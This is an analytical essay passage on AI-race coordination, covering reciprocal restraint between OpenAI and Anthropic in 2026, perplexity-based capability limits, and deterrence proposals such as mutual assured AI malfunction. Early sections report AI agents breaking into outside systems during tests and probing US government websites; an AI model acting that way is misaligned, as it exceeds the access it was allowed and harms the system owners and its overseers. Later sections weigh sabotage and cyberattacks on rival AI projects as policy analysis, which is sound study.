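The largest reciprocated cuts came in 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical ones from its ships and take its bombers off alert. Gorbachev replied eight days later with a list that followed Bush's closely and added a one-year halt to testing. By some estimates, these pledges, made without a treaty, took up to 17,000 short-range weapons out of service.

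Critics of the GRIT reading point out that both governments already wanted to get rid of many of these weapons. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised the possibility that a collapsing Soviet state would lose control of its warheads, and American missiles based in West Germany had lost their targets when the Warsaw Pact dissolved. Still, the speed and content of Gorbachev's reply suggest that Bush's step determined the timing and form of the Soviet cuts, even if Moscow already wanted them. Gorbachev's moratorium, by contrast, was aimed at an American government that had no similar wish to hold back. GRIT therefore seems best suited to an assurance problem, in which both sides would like to hold back but neither dares to go first.

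### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Two AI companies came close to this situation in the summer of 2026, when both paused some training after their models had broken into outside systems during tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and Anthropic's lasted several. Some people in the industry credited the July letter in which employees had asked for a way to slow development. But both companies were also reacting to their own failures, so a common cause is at least as likely as one company responding to the other.

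Anthropic's chief executive then committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In late September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

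On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's scores on a measure called perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that the scores would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but judged shared safety measures urgent enough to outweigh this. He also proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

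On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and "voluntary and unilateral actions" toward them. Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This was probably not a reply to Amodei, because a few hours is little time to prepare such a proposal and Pachocki had made a similar one eight days before.

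The clearest case of reciprocity came on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve and wrote that he was "responding in kind". Historians have no such plain statement of motive for most Cold War concessions. Outsiders had also been pressing Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, had called on it to publish its scores or explain why it thought the measure was poor, and Kaplan did some of both in his article.

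### What perplexity measures

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T to the T tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the model gave three tokens probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛. The loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum score.

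Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These figures must be losses, because a perplexity cannot be below 1. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, the perplexity fell from 2.7 to about 2.2. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

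Developers can use better training methods to get around a limit on computing power, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty. A limit on loss doesn't have this weakness, as long as the gains from those methods show up in pretraining.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three drawbacks of capping pretraining loss. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and a cap would push them toward more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to do tasks by trial and error. In support of the first objection, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models became far more capable. The third objection is more worrying because, according to Nolan, both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the summer's break-ins.

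Comparing companies is also difficult. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for this, but the companies would still have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of training.

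Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a cap could slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. On this estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The estimate may overstate the slowdown at the leading companies, since they would respond to a cap by putting more effort into everything it did not cover.

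### Which rules the exchange fits

The table compares the two kinds of step with Osgood's rules.

| Rule | Publishing loss figures | Pausing or delaying training |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the step in advance | No, each company simply published | Partly, since Anthropic revealed its summer pause afterwards |
| Carry it out, in a way others can check | Partly, since outsiders see the figures but not the tests | Outsiders cannot easily tell |
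| Invite a response without demanding one | Yes | OpenAI's pauses were reactions to incidents, and Anthropic hoped to set an example |
| Keep the ability to retaliate | Yes, either company can stop publishing | Partly, since a company can resume but cannot recover lost time |
| Enlarge the steps if the rival matches them | Too early to tell | No clear sequence |

Anthropic criticized the measure, but its response still fits the pattern because Osgood let the responder choose the form of its concession. Anthropic matched the disclosure and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but declined to endorse loss as the basis for a limit. It had also volunteered other information in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing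 power. OpenAI could respond by publishing the same three figures.

The commitment to outside evaluators fits Osgood's third rule less well, because Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to match it, whereas GRIT relies on inviting a response. A requirement may be more effective than an invitation.

Amodei also differs from Osgood on why rivals would follow. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company with a responsible practice attracts staff and customers, and its competitors adopt the practice to win them back. He asks recruits who joined because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why. This mechanism can work even if the rivals remain just as afraid of each other, but only if people outside the companies can see the practice and care about it. Amodei runs the company that would benefit, so he is not a neutral judge of how strong the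 mechanism is.

Unilateral steps also have a legal advantage. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between competitors would be legally difficult without government support, but two companies that each decide independently to publish a figure need no agreement.

### Why restraint is harder to match

A company that publishes its loss figures gives competitors some information but can go on training. If nobody responds, it has lost little and can stop publishing. A pause sets the company back further and is only partly reversible. Under Osgood's plan, the United States could give up some weapons and still be able to destroy its attacker, but a developer in a commercial race bargains with its lead and loses some of it with each week of restraint.

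ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Two unmatched delays of that length would use up a three-month lead. But the delay is modest relative to the pace of progress. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even a company that made no progress for six weeks would make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before, and Anthropic delayed only pretraining.

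Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved them. A step that requires little sacrifice is easier to match, but it is also weaker evidence of good intentions, especially when the company benefits from looking careful. Nolan observed that both companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety as they prepared to sell shares to the public.

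### Rivals outside the exchange

Osgood wrote about two superpowers whose arsenals far exceeded anyone else's. If OpenAI and Anthropic each pause for six weeks, neither falls behind the other, but both lose six weeks to Google, Meta and the Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. By Raschka's measure, the lead was 93 days in early December, and a six-week pause by every American company would use up 45% of that. Some followers learn from the leaders' models, so they would slow somewhat too.

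The two companies therefore can't fully remove the disadvantage of restraint by matching each other, however much trust they build. The US government could reduce it further by holding other American developers to the same pause, but President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". The US incident channel with China might start a similar series of reciprocal steps between the two governments.

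If the company that catches up is as careful as the two that pause, the world loses little. If it is more reckless, the pause may increase the danger, as the MIRI team warned about partial adoption of its treaty.

### Pauses that nobody can see

A reply to a concession is only useful if the first mover can observe it. Bush and Gorbachev set up no inspections in 1991, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises. A pause in training is harder to verify than the removal of a missile. OpenAI could not have told from outside whether Anthropic's computers were idle in December or training another model, and a company following GRIT needs this kind of information to decide whether to stop or continue.

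Evaluators inside both companies could supply the evidence. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pace and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. One company can admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and this makes its later steps more believable. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November. If the same evaluation organization also had staff in OpenAI, it could tell each company whether the other had paused without revealing how the other's models work.

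### From first steps to a common limit

The first steps between rivals can help even if others refuse to join. The five developers in the earlier examples, each with an independent 2% annual risk, had a combined annual risk of 9.6%. If two of them pause for six weeks and pose no risk during that time, the total falls only to 9.2%. If they use the time to halve their risk for the whole year, it falls to about 7.8%. What a company does during a pause can therefore matter more than the pause itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly told Nolan that the companies needed to spend the extra time on serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing.

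A common limit on capability is different because, if one system beyond the limit could cause an irreversible catastrophe, the limit protects people only while every developer able to cross it holds back. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

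The companies may also be unwilling to go that far. OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but for now he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Both companies can keep exchanging disclosures and short delays without having to act on these statements.

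GRIT could still bring them closer to a limit by giving each evidence of how the other behaves when restraint means giving something up. It would not bring in a developer that prefers to win the race, just as the American government preferred to keep testing in 1985. It also cannot influence a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to cause the harm and had no concession to offer in return.

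## Deterring a single actor

A rival that won't return a concession may still hold back if it expects to lose more than it gains by going ahead. Deterrence creates that expectation by threatening punishment or making the act likely to fail.

Suppose success brings an actor 10 and a detected attempt costs it 40. If p is the chance that someone detects the attempt and responds, the actor's average result is

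10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p

An actor gains on average from an attempt only when p, the chance of detection and response, is below G / (G + C), where G is the gain from success and C is the loss from failure. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, that threshold is 20%. A larger gain raises the threshold, so if success brings 1,000 and the loss stays at 40, p must exceed about 96% to deter the attempt. The actor relies on its own estimate of p, so a response deters it only if it expects that response.

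### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment means threatening the actor with a loss that would hurt even if the act succeeded, such as sanctions, prison or retaliation. Deterrence by denial means making the act likely to fail. If a project takes 2 units of resources to attempt and success brings 10, it stops being worthwhile once the chance of success falls below 20%.

Denial deters only when an attempt takes substantial money or effort. The RAND researcher Karl Mueller makes this point in a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. If an attack takes almost no money or effort, an attacker has little reason not to try it, however poor the odds. Good defences may then stop most attacks without discouraging anyone from trying.

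### Deterring use and deterring construction

During the Cold War, each superpower deterred the other from using weapons that it already had. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares that standoff with a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Write π for the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D for the damage from retaliation, and I for the cost of the strike itself. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

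V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If I is 2, the damage D is 100 and the strike has a 50% chance of working, the prize must be worth more than 104. Doubling D raises this threshold to 204. If D stays at 100 but the strike has only a 10% chance of working, the prize must be worth more than 920.

In the paper's AGI race, nobody can threaten a second strike, and a developer that waits does not make a catastrophe any less likely. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect a developer's decision to go ahead. The size would matter if the other developers would also stop, or if someone could stop them, because waiting could then make a catastrophe less likely.

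A threat against building the system might stop an actor. It could also prevent accidents, which threats against misuse do not. But a government would have to act against a project that has not yet harmed anyone and may never.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for deterring states from building superintelligence, called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). A state that tries to build superintelligence before everyone else should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because the state might dominate them if it kept control of the system, and the system might endanger them all if it didn't. Their responses could escalate from covert interference and cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres.

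Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation and that governments should make it more stable. Their argument assumes that states can detect a rival's project, can disable it, would rather do so than let it succeed, and can convince the rival of this.

### Seeing a rival's project

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for well-resourced states to spy on them. Hendrycks and Khoja most want states to watch for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers.

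It is harder to tell when a project has crossed that line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, so a developer can approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. A model trained to write ordinary software also gets better at AI research, and a recursion might take only days or weeks. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. MIRI adds that their plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

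Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everybody would notice a national blackout, while a recursion could happen in a data centre that looks unchanged.

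MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Other states could monitor these more easily, but the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

### Disabling it

Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

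MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, since developers can return to a saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the crisis simulations MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. MIRI acknowledges this is a small sample. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes for RAND that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

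Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue, because protecting a project diverts money and effort from research. The value of a delay also depends on what the saboteur wants to prevent. The American lead is only about three months, so a delay of that length might eliminate it, along with any hope of dominance, but would only postpone an accident.

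Better defences against covert sabotage and cyberattacks could make the situation more dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if these methods stopped working, states would have only the threat of missile strikes left.

### Preferring sabotage to a rival's success

Suppose that a state would lose 100 units of value if a rival came to dominate it. Attacking the rival's project has a 50% chance of stopping it and a 20% chance of starting a war in which the state would lose 200 units. If q is the chance that an undisturbed project leads to domination, the state's expected loss is 100q if it accepts the project and 40 + 50q if it attacks. Attacking is better only if q is above 80%. If the attack were certain to stop the project, this threshold would fall to 40%.

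Several critics doubt that q is so high. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, vary its procedures at random and isolate its weapons from computer networks, and the attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart. Mueller suggests that China might let the Americans reach AGI first and then try to use it better.

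Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no government faces a single moment when it must attack or lose. He sees no sign so far that American or Chinese officials think such a moment is near.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They also expect governments to change their ideas, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

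In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

A government's beliefs about AGI may matter more than what AGI can do. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. President Trump has done the opposite, saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

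### Being believed

Even a believable threat of sabotage may not stop a project. Mueller, Mazarr and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman point out that a state loses about as much by halting a project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged. If a project costs 2, success brings 10 and sabotage is 70% likely to stop it, the state still gains 1 on average by trying. Saboteurs could threaten to destroy more than the project, but this would increase the risk of war and make the threat harder to believe.

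Hendrycks and Khoja offer a good answer to the RAND objection. Rivals can limit their threats to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, so a state that complies keeps most of its AI programme. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that early, limited sabotage can show that a rival is serious, and that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the whole sequence is, with China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The figures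 are one person's judgment, but the combined probability falls quickly when several uncertain steps must all hold. Even if each step were 80% likely, the whole sequence would have only a 51% chance.

### One strong state may be enough

Deterrence requires neither the target's consent nor a universal treaty. In the opening example, one state with a 25% chance of detecting and answering an attempt could deter it alone. Three weaker states with independent chances of 10% each could also deter it, since there would be a 27% chance that at least one responds. A fourth state's refusal to help would not reduce that chance.

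Any of these states can also attack a harmless project by mistake, and each additional state adds to that risk. As in the unilateralist's curse, one government's error is enough, and here whether an attack happens depends on the most alarmed government. An attack meant to prevent a single-actor harm could itself cause one by starting a nuclear war.

False alarms could be common because dangerous projects are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 large AI projects cross a red line, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of those 5 but also wrongly flag 10% of the other 95. They would raise 14 alarms on average, of which 9.5 would be false.

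Waiting for better evidence may also seem unsafe. Suppose a project has an even chance of being dangerous, and sabotage is 60% likely to work now. In a year the state will know whether the project is dangerous, but stronger defences will have reduced the chance of successful sabotage to 30%. Attacking now has a 30% chance of stopping a dangerous project, while waiting has a 15% chance. A state that cares only about stopping the danger will attack now, even though the project has an even chance of being harmless. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

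Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world. To reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, their plan includes inspections, limited first responses and talks about red lines. But a government that has publicly threatened sabotage may find it harder to ignore an uncertain warning.

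Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might want to make it more stable by building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and by not using the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see and disrupt each other's work. But weaker security would also make it easier for criminals to steal a dangerous model.

### Reassuring a state that might attack

The leading state can also try to convince its rivals that they have no need to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models this as a game. State A is about to gain overwhelming power from AI, and only A knows whether it would use that power to threaten state B's survival. A sends a signal of restraint, and B then decides whether to attack before A's AI is ready. If B would lose 30 units in a conflict and 100 if A dominated it, B does better to hold back when it thinks A is more than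 70% likely to show restraint, so the signal can work without removing all of B's doubt.

An aggressive state could send the same signal, wait until its AI was ready and then break its word. The signal rules this out only if the penalty for breaking the promise outweighs the gains from domination. A financial penalty that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country made rich by AI, and a new leader might not share the old one's intentions. One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

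Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He would also have them improve intelligence, keep investing in AI, and build defences that help society withstand attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience over winning or restricting the race. These plans could make war less likely, but they give up the threat that was meant to restrain a reckless developer.

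### Four actors

Harm can come from malice, private gain or honest error, and the same threat affects each cause differently.

A rival state has cities, an economy and armed forces to lose, so others can punish it for using a weapon. Fearon is less worried about states than about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological weapons, partly because states can deter one another. It is harder to stop a state from building superintelligence if that state believes its survival depends on the project. A nuclear-armed state can also threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks its data centres, which weakens the threat of sabotage.

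**A company** is easier to deter because its own government can fine it, prosecute its managers or close a project without starting a war. But a fine can't take more than the company owns. If a company would gain 10 from a risky release that goes unpunished and lose at most 15 from one that is punished, the chance of detection and punishment must exceed 40% to deter it. Criminal penalties for managers or a licence that regulators can withdraw may work better than larger fines.

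A foreign government has less direct influence over the company and may have to threaten the company's home state. It may also fail to distinguish the company from the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company could therefore provoke an attack on its country with a project that the country's government does not control.

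A terrorist group that wants the catastrophe will ignore threats of punishment, but denial can still keep it from getting a capable model, the necessary materials or access to a target. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues combine MAIM with limits on the spread of advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities. Governments can also deter the group's potential suppliers, such as a company that would sell it computing power, because suppliers usually have much more to lose than the group does. But deterring suppliers won't stop someone who has already downloaded a dangerous model and no longer needs them.

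A penalty may fail to deter even a careful laboratory from a project that could accidentally cause a catastrophe, if the laboratory underestimates the risk. Suppose the project is worth 10 to the laboratory, which faces a penalty of 600 if the project causes an accident. If the laboratory knows that the chance of an accident is 2%, the expected penalty is 12 and it gives up the project. If it wrongly believes the chance is 0.1%, it expects a penalty of only 0.6 and goes ahead. After a large enough catastrophe, there might also be nobody left to impose the penalty.

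Threats can deter a laboratory from a risky project even when it does not expect the bad outcome, provided the penalty is for the project rather than the outcome. Suppose regulators ban the project, have a 25% chance of catching the laboratory if it goes ahead, and impose a penalty of 40 if they catch it. The laboratory would lose 2.5 on average by continuing, however safe it believes the work to be. Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal to direct threats at recursion uses the same principle.

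A ban can prevent an accident only if regulators know which projects are dangerous. If they, like the laboratory, mistake a dangerous project for a safe one, they will permit it. Severe penalties for accidents can also give a laboratory a reason to hide a small failure that would have warned everyone else. Regulators would do better to punish concealment and forbidden work than failures that laboratories report honestly.
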